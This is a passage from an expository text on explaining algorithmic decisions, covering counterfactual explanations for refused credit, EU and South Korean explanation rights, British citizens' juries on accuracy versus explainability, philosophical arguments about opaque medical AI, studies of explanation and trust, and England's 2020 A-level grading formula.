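The company might write to her that it would have accepted her if she had missed no payments, or if she had earned €3,600 a month. Both statements are true, and she learns from them that the company used her payment record and her income. If she paid both bills on time, she knows that correcting the record would get her the contract. If she missed them, she can wait until they no longer count or look for a better-paid job.

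### What the applicant does not learn

The letter does not mention that moving house counts against her. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays exactly €3,600. Her score is now 20 + 36 − 16 − 10 = 30, and the company refuses her again, although she did what the letter suggested. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the same problem with length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to raise her income may lose the loan because she has not been in the new job for long. The condition that all other inputs stay the same is often impossible to meet in real life.

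The letter may also be little help if she wants to contest the decision. If she can prove that one of the two missed payments was an error, but not the other, she cannot tell from the letter whether that would be enough to change the result. It would not, because she would score 32. She also cannot object that moving house is a poor reason to refuse someone a phone contract, because she does not know that it counted.

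A more serious problem is that a discriminatory formula could produce the same letter. Suppose the company starts everyone at 25 instead of 20 and takes off 5 points for living in the applicant's district. She still scores 24, and she would still score 40 with no missed payments or reach 35 with an income of €3,600, so the letter remains true. But someone with the same record in another district would need an income of only €3,100.

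Counterfactuals can sometimes reveal discrimination. When Wachter and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts law students' results, the smallest changes that would have given two black students an average score included changing their race to white. The method revealed this only because it could change a student's race. A company that wants to give practical advice will limit the search to things people can change, so race will never appear. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants may believe the decision depended on factors they controlled when it did not.

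US credit law takes a different approach, which Barocas and colleagues compare with counterfactuals. A lender must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. One officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which her points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people typically earn €2,400, have missed one payment and have not moved, which gives them 20 + 24 − 8 − 0 = 36 points. The applicant scores one point more than they do on income, eight fewer on payments and five fewer on moves. A US notice would therefore list missed payments and recent moves, but not income.

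This tells her about the move, so she can object to it, but it doesn't tell her what she would need to do to be accepted. Official guidance even allows the notice to list "length of residence" without indicating whether it was too long or too short. A good explanation would include both kinds of information, because a person may want both to challenge the decision and to do better next time.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

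Most refused applicants could reach the cut-off in several ways. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and reports that nearly all existing methods supply only one type of sufficient reason for an individual case. For the phone applicant, having no missed payments would be sufficient but not necessary. She could earn more instead, so if she is told about only one option, someone has to choose which.

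Which change is smallest depends on how the company compares euros with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that input typically varies among the people in the data. Suppose this measure is 1 for missed payments and 0.5 for income in thousands of euros. Removing both missed payments then counts as 2 / 1 = 2, and earning €1,100 more counts as 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2. A company that mentions only the smaller change will mention the payments. If its customers' incomes varied slightly more, by 0.6, the second figure would fall to about 1.8, and the company would mention income instead. The applicant and the formula are the same in both cases, and neither calculation considers which change would be easier for her.

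Barocas and colleagues point out that this gives the company a new kind of power. A lender that offers loans at several interest rates, for example, could tell applicants how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most. To advise an applicant in her own interest instead, it would have to know about her health, family and plans, which most people would not want to tell a lender.

The company could avoid choosing by giving her many counterfactuals, but these may reveal the formula. If it tells the phone applicant all the scores in the table above, she can work out that a missed payment subtracts 8 points, a move subtracts 5 and an extra thousand euros adds 10, and then that everyone starts at 20. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct. Still, a company that wants to protect its secrets has a reason to disclose little, and under the Vienna ruling it would have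 to defend that reason before an authority or a court.

Counterfactuals can also go out of date. If the company raises its cut-off to 42 while the applicant is waiting for her missed payments to expire, she will be refused with a score of 40. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. That would be fair to the applicant, but it could require a lender to make loans it now has good reason to think will fail.

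### How legal experts judged explanations of a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to judge explanations from existing software. They designed the study before the Vienna ruling. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts imagined that they were legal advisers at a bank whose opaque model had refused credit to two customers. The model was right that one customer was a risk but wrong about the other. All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart for that customer, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from a program called LORE. One rule gave the reason for the refusal,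 and the other showed what would have changed it.

None of the explanations clearly satisfied the experts. They found the general chart the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer. They were divided on the individual SHAP chart and on the rules, which one expert thought "too difficult for a random bank consumer".

The counterfactuals did somewhat better. The experts said these helped them understand the decision, though they still had questions, and a small majority thought a customer could use them to contest it. But most thought the counterfactuals would be unclear to an average customer and would not help anyone check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert said the explanation seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. The letter in the invented phone example has the same weakness, since it stays the same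 when the company adds a penalty for the district.

The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. In the interviews, they generally preferred plain text combined with pictures. Some wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as explain it, which is close to what Babic and colleagues propose.

With only nine participants, a "small majority" could depend on one person's answer, and only six of them judged the counterfactuals. State and colleagues say that most of their experts were academics and that some of their questions were leading. The experts were also guessing what ordinary customers would understand. Their doubts about lawfulness are stronger evidence, because they specialise in that question. These doubts suggest that a court should hesitate before accepting a counterfactual as a complete explanation. The Court of Justice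 said only that the Vienna court could accept one.

### Newer rights in the EU and South Korea

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human makes based on the software's output, so the bank's applicant could use it even if a loan officer had thought carefully about her case.

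In other ways the new right is narrower. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. The Act also covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The invented phone score is a formula that someone could have written by hand, so it would probably not qualify. The GDPR applies to it anyway, and in this respect is closer to Robbins's view that the duty to explain should depend on the decision, not the technology.

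It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to give organisations more time. Under the new version of *Article 113*, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections on high-risk systems do not apply to uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in one of the postponed sections. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organisations that use AI, says that in practice they depend on the supplier's instructions for the information they need to give an explanation. The supplier's duty to provide those instructions has also been postponed.

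The GDPR may change as well. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and that these were still being negotiated when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result if the system significantly affects their lives, safety or basic rights. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as loan-screening systems, must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria and an outline of the training data.

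The Korean wording is close to the "procedure and principles" of the Vienna ruling, and its mention of training data goes beyond what the Court required. But the Korean duties apply only as far as an explanation is technically possible. A lender in Seoul with a model that nobody can explain might therefore have a defence that the Court of Justice has ruled out for Dun & Bradstreet.

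## Two British citizens' juries: would the public give up accuracy for an explanation?

Some people might prefer not to have a right to an explanation if the AI systems they can understand make more mistakes than the others. In early 2019, two groups of British citizens each spent five days considering how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

### Three systems and four decisions

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, was working with the Alan Turing Institute on guidance about explaining AI decisions. The ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, in which organisers pay a cross-section of the public to hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and reach a conclusion. The first jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the second in Manchester a week later, according to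 the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method and helped to run both.

The organisers chose two juries of 18 people from 451 applicants to match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). The jurors also resembled the public in their doubts about AI. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 said they were not comfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improves.

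Over the first two days, the jurors heard from one expert on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one on the law, one who argued for putting accuracy first and one who argued for explanations. They then considered three imaginary systems, whose accuracy the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives:

| System | Type of model | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert system | 75%, worse than a human expert | Full: someone can trace the reasoning from start to end |
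| B | Random forest | 85%, about as good as a human expert | Partial: which factors matter, but not how |
| C | Deep learning | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

The jurors had to choose one system for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders the police should offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

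| Task | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Large majorities wanted the opaque system in hospitals, but far fewer jurors wanted it elsewhere. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B and the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems.

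At least ten of the jurors who chose C for kidney patients still valued explanations. Thirteen jurors thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive one, but only three voted for a system that would provide any. In the police scenario, 15 jurors gave up accuracy instead, choosing A although it would make 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions and C would make five.

### What the jurors wanted explanations for

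In the stroke scenario, jurors cared most about a fast and correct diagnosis. They pointed out that doctors do not normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that an explanation could come later. Some also thought patients could do little with an explanation, since they can't change the medical facts behind the diagnosis.

Jurors wanted explanations to show rejected job applicants how to do better next time and offenders what to work on during rehabilitation. They also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions and check them for bias. Bias worried them more when the data came from human judgments than when it came from medical tests. Accuracy seemed less important to them in recruitment because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job.

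These are much the same purposes that Wachter and colleagues gave for counterfactual explanations, and they suggest a more useful distinction than the one between healthcare and everything else. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude from the votes that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of entitling everyone to an explanation. But two medical tasks and two others are too few to show that medicine made the difference. The stroke decision was also urgent, and the patient could not influence it. If a hospital used software to decide which patients to admit to a weight-loss programme, the jurors' own reasons would support giving an explanation.

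By the end, no juror thought an AI system should explain its decisions in every context, according to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester. Most felt it need not do so where people would not usually explain theirs. This standard is convenient because everyone knows roughly what to expect from a doctor or an employer. It also allows AI to explain too little wherever professionals have always done so.

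The ICO also asked the jurors what else could build confidence in AI decisions. Six of the ten suggestions they ranked as most effective concerned education and public awareness, for example about how such systems work. This suggests that some of what Floridi and colleagues hoped to achieve through explicability would have to come from schools and broadcasters rather than from explanations of particular decisions. The ranking doesn't show that education matters more than explanations to the jurors, because the question was about what could help besides explanations.

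### How the question shaped the votes

The jurors could not choose a system that was both accurate and easy to explain. The organisers knew that some experts consider this trade-off artificial, but they wanted a clear choice to reveal how much people value explanations. On tables of patient data, as in the pneumonia study, readable models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones.

The votes therefore apply only to accuracy gaps as large as those in the scenarios. A juror who chose C over A thought a full explanation was worth less than 20 percentage points of accuracy, but she might have chosen A if the gap had been one point. Anyone citing the stroke vote to justify an opaque system would first need to show that the readable alternatives are much less accurate.

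The ICO admits that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy and that jurors did not hear about robustness, or how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. Jurors were also not told how the 95% figure had been measured. The faulty asthma rule would have improved a pneumonia model's test results, so a careful juror might have wanted to know whether the stroke system had similar faults.

The ICO also notes that the questions may have led jurors to think about the many people who would get a correct decision rather than the few who would get a wrong one. One juror compared the kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is a good argument for not explaining the match to the patient who gets the kidney, but the patients who did not get it are more likely to ask why.

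In the medical scenarios, jurors also heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from someone who supports stroke patients. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone a system might reject. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison. Hearing from a rejected applicant would probably have made jurors keener on explanations, which might have widened the gap between the medical and other votes.

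McGrath (2021) reanalyses the juries in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* and questions the headline finding. McGrath reads the jurors as ambivalent and argues that other measures, and other forms of explanation, could have led to a different result. The kidney vote is consistent with ambivalence, because so many jurors valued an explanation but voted against it. A single choice between three systems does not record that they valued it.

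Framing accounts less well for the differences between the tasks, since the three accuracy figures were the same in all of them. And if the framing favoured accuracy, the 15 jurors who chose the least accurate system for the police did so despite it. Their votes are probably the strongest evidence from the juries that some people will give up a lot of accuracy for an explanation.

The RSA, a British society that promotes public debate, held juries on AI in similar fields, and their findings give some support for the difference between tasks. In healthcare, participants worried chiefly that AI would lack empathy. They raised worries about explanations in recruitment, and in criminal justice they wanted human oversight and someone to hold accountable. Doctors may want more explanation than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable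 AI, though nobody had told them that it might be less accurate.

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) explore whether citizens' juries could be an alternative to ethics frameworks that experts draw up without the people affected. The British juries are a reason for caution, because ordinary people voted on options that experts had written.

### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

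The philosopher Alex John London made a more general case for accuracy in 2019, which Cheon and Buijsman (2026) have since tried to answer in *Accuracy is not all you need!* London starts from the fact that doctors often know a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

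London thinks this is often safer, because a trial can establish that a treatment helps even when the theory behind it is wrong. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they were convinced by a theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Patients suffered as a result before trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London argues that if doctors may use lithium, they may also use an opaque system that has proved more accurate than the alternatives. A hospital that insists on a simpler and less accurate system will miss diagnoses it could have made. He calls a blanket preference for simpler systems a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring other benefits that make up for this. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a preference for opaque systems could also be lethal,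 because a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output.

The comparison between AI and lithium depends on how well the AI has been tested. A drug trial gives the treatment to patients and records what happens to them. Developers usually test a model on old records, which show how well it predicts but not what would happen if doctors followed it. London accepts this and calls for trials that compare AI systems with standard care before hospitals adopt them.

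He also replies to the asthma case, arguing that the model was right about patients who received the usual care. The mistake was using it to decide who could safely go home, which is a different question. London would restrict every system to the exact task it has been tested on.

This is sensible, and it would have kept the pneumonia networks away from patients. But the researchers noticed the mismatch between the two questions because they could read the asthma rule. Without it, they might have thought the model had been trained to answer the question they were asking. A trial in which the model decided whom to send home would also have exposed the danger, but only after some asthmatics had gone home and become seriously ill, whereas reading a model can reveal such a fault without harming patients.

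### Believing a well-tested process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give London's position a philosophical basis. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

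Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results reflect core features of the model and do not depend on some accident of how someone built it.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field endorse it.

They also argue that an explanation cannot replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor has no reason to believe the explanation unless she knows how the second program works, which calls for a third. This is a fair objection to a post-hoc explanation that nobody has checked, but people can check one without a third program to explain the second. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did so when they ran SHAP on a model they could read. The objection doesn't apply to an additive model, which needs no second program.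 Durán and Jongsma also allow that transparency can add to the evidence for reliability.

Computational reliabilism demands more than a high accuracy score because it gives experts a role. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later work by Durán, discusses software that labels suspects as criminals. Buijsman explains that a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a technical test, but would still fail under computational reliabilism because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

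The example is easy because everyone knows which inputs the system uses. An expert applying the same test to the bank's lending model would have to find out which of its many inputs affected the result, and in which direction. So a theory meant to work without intelligibility seems to need a little of it whenever a model has so many inputs that a bad one could go unnoticed.

In Durán and Jongsma's account, doctors still have to use their own judgment when a reliable system makes a recommendation. Their example is a system that warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both do so for the sake of safety. Both may believe the warning, but they still have to decide what risk to take with this baby and discuss it with the parents.

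They also doubt that transparency matters as much for public acceptance as others have suggested. They say a few interview studies found that patients accept medical AI because it is reliable, because doctors are properly trained to use it and because a doctor remains involved. The juries were consistent with this, since even jurors who were happy with an unexplained kidney match thought it was the doctor's job to tell the patient and answer questions. These jurors may have trusted the doctor and the health service as much as the software.

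### Is a reliable process fair?

Cheon agrees with London that nobody needs to explain how a pill works if it is safe and effective and doctors know when to use it. But Cheon argues that reliability is not enough where due process matters. People who apply for a job or face prosecution expect a fair procedure as well as a correct result, and a high rate of correct results does not show that the procedure was fair.

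This reply works well for the police scenario. Suppose system C correctly predicts 95% of reoffending but counts it against a man that his brother has been in prison. He could reasonably object to that, even if the prediction about him was correct. If nobody knows what information the system uses, he can't make the objection and the police can't answer it.

The reply is weak in the stroke case, because the patient wants the right diagnosis and isn't competing with anyone for it. Cheon concedes that accuracy can come first in diagnosis.

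Kidney matching is a harder case because doctors need accurate predictions to avoid wasting organs, but they are also dividing a scarce resource among people who all have a claim to it. The jurors treated it like the stroke diagnosis. One called system C the fairest because "it shortlists on organ suitability alone", though nobody could know this about a system that gives no explanation. Another juror warned that the data might favour people who were already in better health.

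A defender of accuracy could answer that hospitals can check for unfairness by comparing results for different groups. But as with race in the kidney queue, the comparison would not show how the system had treated a particular patient, and it might miss an odd rule that affects only a few people.

### Accurate advice, poor decisions

The first of Buijsman's two arguments accepts London's view that outcomes are what matter. Hospitals and employers rarely let software make a serious decision alone. A person sees the software's advice and then decides, so the decision can be much more or less accurate than the advice.

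Buijsman cites several experiments that show how much less accurate people can be than the system helping them. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. People without help were right in 55.5% of cases, and people with help in 53.9%. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

Other people rely on the software too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those whose system had 75%, because the better system made them less careful. Systems B and A in the juries had these same accuracies. Jurors who chose B for recruitment presumably expected it to lead to better decisions than A, but this experiment suggests it might not.

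The experiments are a good objection to choosing a system by its accuracy alone, but they give less support to explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people the importance of each factor, or a counterfactual, improves their decisions little or not at all. He replies that these displays do not help people understand the system either, so the experiments are little evidence of what real understanding would do. In a few studies, explanations designed for one particular task did reduce overreliance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* gives a more optimistic account of existing methods, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

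If Buijsman is right about the displays, his argument supports a kind of explanation that he admits nobody can yet give for most opaque systems. He also concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better final decisions in practice. A hospital could find out whether a system does so by testing doctors and software together, which is close to the trials that London wants.

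### Being heard

Buijsman's second argument is about procedural justice, or how fairly a decision is made. On one view, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, an imperfect procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. A criminal trial, for example, is just because it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Buijsman thinks that people who defend opaque systems on grounds of accuracy tacitly hold this view. London does seem to hold it, but the claim is less fair to Durán and Jongsma, who say that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it.

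Critics of the outcome view think a defendant should be allowed to speak even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing him. Buijsman agrees, and adds that people can't put their case well if they don't know what the decision depends on. They need to know this before the decision so they can plan and present themselves, and afterwards so they can point out mistakes.

Some jurors had the same thought about the police, and preferred system A partly because it left more room for conversation with an officer, who could take remorse into account. An offender can give the officer information that the software lacks, whereas a patient having a stroke has much less to add and no time to add it. The argument from procedural justice is therefore weak in the stroke case, where the jurors cared least about explanations.

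Someone who objects to the police using such software at all needs to know its purpose, error rate and biases, which the police can publish without explaining how the model works. Buijsman accepts this, so his argument requires explanations only for objections to individual decisions.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, doubt that it requires them even there. They argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves procedural fairness, and that transparency about the algorithm does not. This view is close to that of Babic and colleagues and has the same problem, since a decision can have an excellent justification even if the software produced it for a bad reason.

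### Keeping opaque systems away from the final decision

Buijsman still wants hospitals and employers to use opaque AI, but for tasks other than recommending the final decision, so that a person can explain that decision without mentioning the software. He gives three examples.

One system helps doctors when they suspect a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests which tests would reduce their uncertainty but leaves the diagnosis to them, and they base it on test results they understand. In a Swedish breast cancer study, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The remaining radiologist worked independently of it, and women had further tests if either the radiologist or the system found a possible cancer. This arrangement saved work and detected more cancers. In the third example, an insurance company's software pays claims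 that it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Everyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from a person.

With arrangements like these, the jurors might not have had to choose between accuracy and explanation. Blackman, reviewing the debate about medical AI, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

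The arrangements work better for some decisions than for others. In the breast cancer study, a woman has no further tests if neither the radiologist nor the software selects her. Nobody can tell her why the software did not select her, though she at least has the radiologist's judgment.

The insurance method works only because paying one claim does not prevent the company from paying another. A shortlist, however, has a fixed number of places. If software automatically gave some of them to the candidates it rated highest, the people reading the remaining applications would have fewer places to give, and could not fully explain a rejection without explaining why the software had chosen someone else. The same is true of kidneys, the case in which 33 of the 36 jurors were willing to do without an explanation.

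## Two grading algorithms: does explaining a system make people trust it?

The British jurors voted on imaginary systems, and nobody measured whether an explanation made them trust one more. Students, however, have been graded by real ones. In an online course in the mid-2010s, a researcher varied how much students learned about the algorithm behind their grades and then asked how much they trusted the grading. In England in 2020, a formula set the school-leaving grades of a whole year group. The officials who designed it had chosen it partly because it was easy to explain. Students in the course did not trust the grading more as they learned more about it, and the English formula did not start with an advantage in public trust. These results are not what we would expect if explicability builds public trust, as Floridi and colleagues claim.

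### Three ways to explain a grade

Large online courses have too many students for teachers to mark every essay, so students often mark each other's. By the mid-2010s, algorithms that correct for harsh, lenient or careless markers had made these grades 30% more accurate. It was unclear how to explain the corrections to students, most of whom thought their grade was a simple average.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three explanations. The idea came from a class in which some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. Students with the harsher graders calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when the instructor showed them the original and adjusted grades.

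In the online course, students first graded their own essays. They later received a grade based on their peers' marks, along with one of three texts chosen at random:

- The short text was one sentence, which gave the grade and said that it came from the student's peers.
- The procedural text added that the system had adjusted the grade for the markers' bias and accuracy. It named the statistical method and said that this allowed for easy and harsh graders.
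- The full text added the individual marks and showed how the system had adjusted them.

Of the 103 students in the analysis, 39 saw the short text, 34 the procedural text and 30 the full text. On the same page, they rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted students as disappointed if they had given themselves over two points more than they received.

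| Text | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedural | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Full | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Overall, the amount of explanation made no significant difference to trust, but its effect depended on whether students had got the grade they expected. Among students who saw the short text, those who were disappointed with their grade trusted the system much less than the rest. This gap disappeared among students who saw the procedural text but came back among those who saw the full text. Kizilcec concludes that designers should explain neither too little nor too much.

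One possible reason is that people accept a bad result more easily if they think the procedure was fair. The individual marks may then have drawn students' attention back to the result. The marks may also have confused students, since those who saw the full text said they understood the grading less well than those who saw the procedural one.

The finding that more information can reduce trust needs some caution. The groups of disappointed students must have been small, and Kizilcec tested the trust gap between them and the other students within each text, without directly comparing disappointed students who saw different texts. The gap also closed partly because the other students reported less trust. Disappointed students scored 0.70 higher with the procedural text than with the short one, while the others scored 0.48 lower.

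The procedural text probably did not work by making the algorithm intelligible, either. Few students would have known what "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades" was, but they could easily understand that somebody had thought about harsh graders and adjusted for them. Kizilcec notes that the text presented the adjustment as a fair way to reduce bias, and thinks this may have been necessary for the good response.

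No one checked whether the disappointed students were right to complain, either. Some had presumably overrated their essays, and others may have had careless markers, but they all read the same reassurance in the procedural text. A student who read the full text could at least see whether one marker had given her a much lower grade than the rest. Yet disappointed students trusted the grading least after reading this text, which gave them the most information to judge it by.

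### Ninety studies and a weak correlation

Kizilcec found that earlier research on transparency and trust had mixed results, and the results are still mixed. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for research published between 2017 and 2024 and combined the results of 90 studies. The average correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it was 0.196, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They call this correlation moderate in some parts of the paper and weak in others. "Weak" seems more accurate, because explainability then accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04).

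The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of that variation is beyond what chance would produce. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or roughly between 0.01 and 0.38. So in some settings explanations go with almost no extra trust, and in others with nearly twice the average amount. One possible reason, based on Kizilcec's experiment, is that researchers rarely record whether people got the result they expected.

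Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations lead to warranted trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, which measures how people feel about a system but not whether their trust is warranted. A truthful explanation should lower trust in a bad system, as with the bank's model that turned away sound borrowers from one district. If researchers tested perfect explanations on ten good systems and ten bad ones, the average correlation could therefore be zero.

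Atf and Lewis recommend that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, even if users do not immediately trust them. They also borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust something, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Kizilcec's procedural text was closer to enforcement, and the full text was closer to empowerment.

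### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

Researchers can get closer to measuring warranted trust by watching what people do when a system is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People who rely on a system appropriately can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

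Explanations look less useful by this measure than they do in the questionnaires. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from correct advice, which people followed 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

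The explanations may simply have made people more willing to agree with the system. That improves decisions when the system is usually right, but would worsen them if it were usually wrong. People most need an explanation when they don't know whether the system is reliable.

Experience with AI may make some difference. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the system's suggestion and could then switch. Among people whose first answer was wrong, written explanations persuaded 76.7% of those without experience of AI to switch to a correct suggestion, but only 51.1% of those with experience. These figures have to be read alongside how often people switched to wrong answers, because someone who accepted every suggestion would score 100%. Experienced participants with written explanations switched to wrong answers 36.9% of the time, so they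 could tell good suggestions from bad ones, though not very well.

Trust may even discourage people from checking. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its verdicts (a correlation of 0.425) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't establish that trust caused people to check less, but anyone trying to raise trust should want to know whether it does.

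In all these experiments, individual users looked at one piece of advice. Floridi and colleagues made their claim about the public, most of whom never see such advice and hear about a system only when something goes wrong.

### England's formula for A-level grades

A levels are exams that students in England take at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange grades without them and keep national results similar to those of earlier years.

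Schools sent in the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. In the summary of its report on the 2020 awards, Ofqual explains that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades, and that their predictions tend to be optimistic. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or A* (the top grade). With the teachers' grades, the figure would have been 37.7%.

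Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced their grades in most classes. It tested about a dozen methods on results from 2019 and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without disadvantaging particular groups. It also considered how easily it could explain each method to schools. People wrote the chosen formula rather than using machine learning, and the numbers in it came from past exam results.

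The full account is in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each subject at each school, the formula predicts what percentage of students should get a given grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the percentage who got that grade or better at the school in the previous three years. The other terms adjust for whether this year's class is stronger or weaker. Ofqual took the students' results in GCSEs, the exams they had taken at 16, and looked up how students across the country with similar results had done at A level. It used this to predict results for the school's earlier students (p) and its current ones (q). Some students had no GCSE results on record, so r reduces the adjustment in proportion to how many were missing.

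In an invented class of 20 history students, all have GCSE results, so r is 1. They did rather better in their GCSEs than earlier students at the school. Nobody at the school has had an A* in three years, and the adjustment still gives this class none.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Prediction for past students (p) | Prediction for this class (q) | Formula's result (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
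| A | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| B | 40% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For grade A, for example, the formula gives 10 + 1 × (20 − 15) = 15%. In a class of 20 that means three As, followed by seven Bs, seven Cs and three Ds. The exam board then hands out these grades in the order of the teachers' ranking:

| Rank in class | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
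|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A |
| 4–5 | A | B |
| 6–10 | B | B |
| 11–13 | B | C |
| 14–17 | C | C |
| 18–20 | C | D |

Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. A final national step, which this example leaves out, could change the grades of students who were close to a grade boundary.

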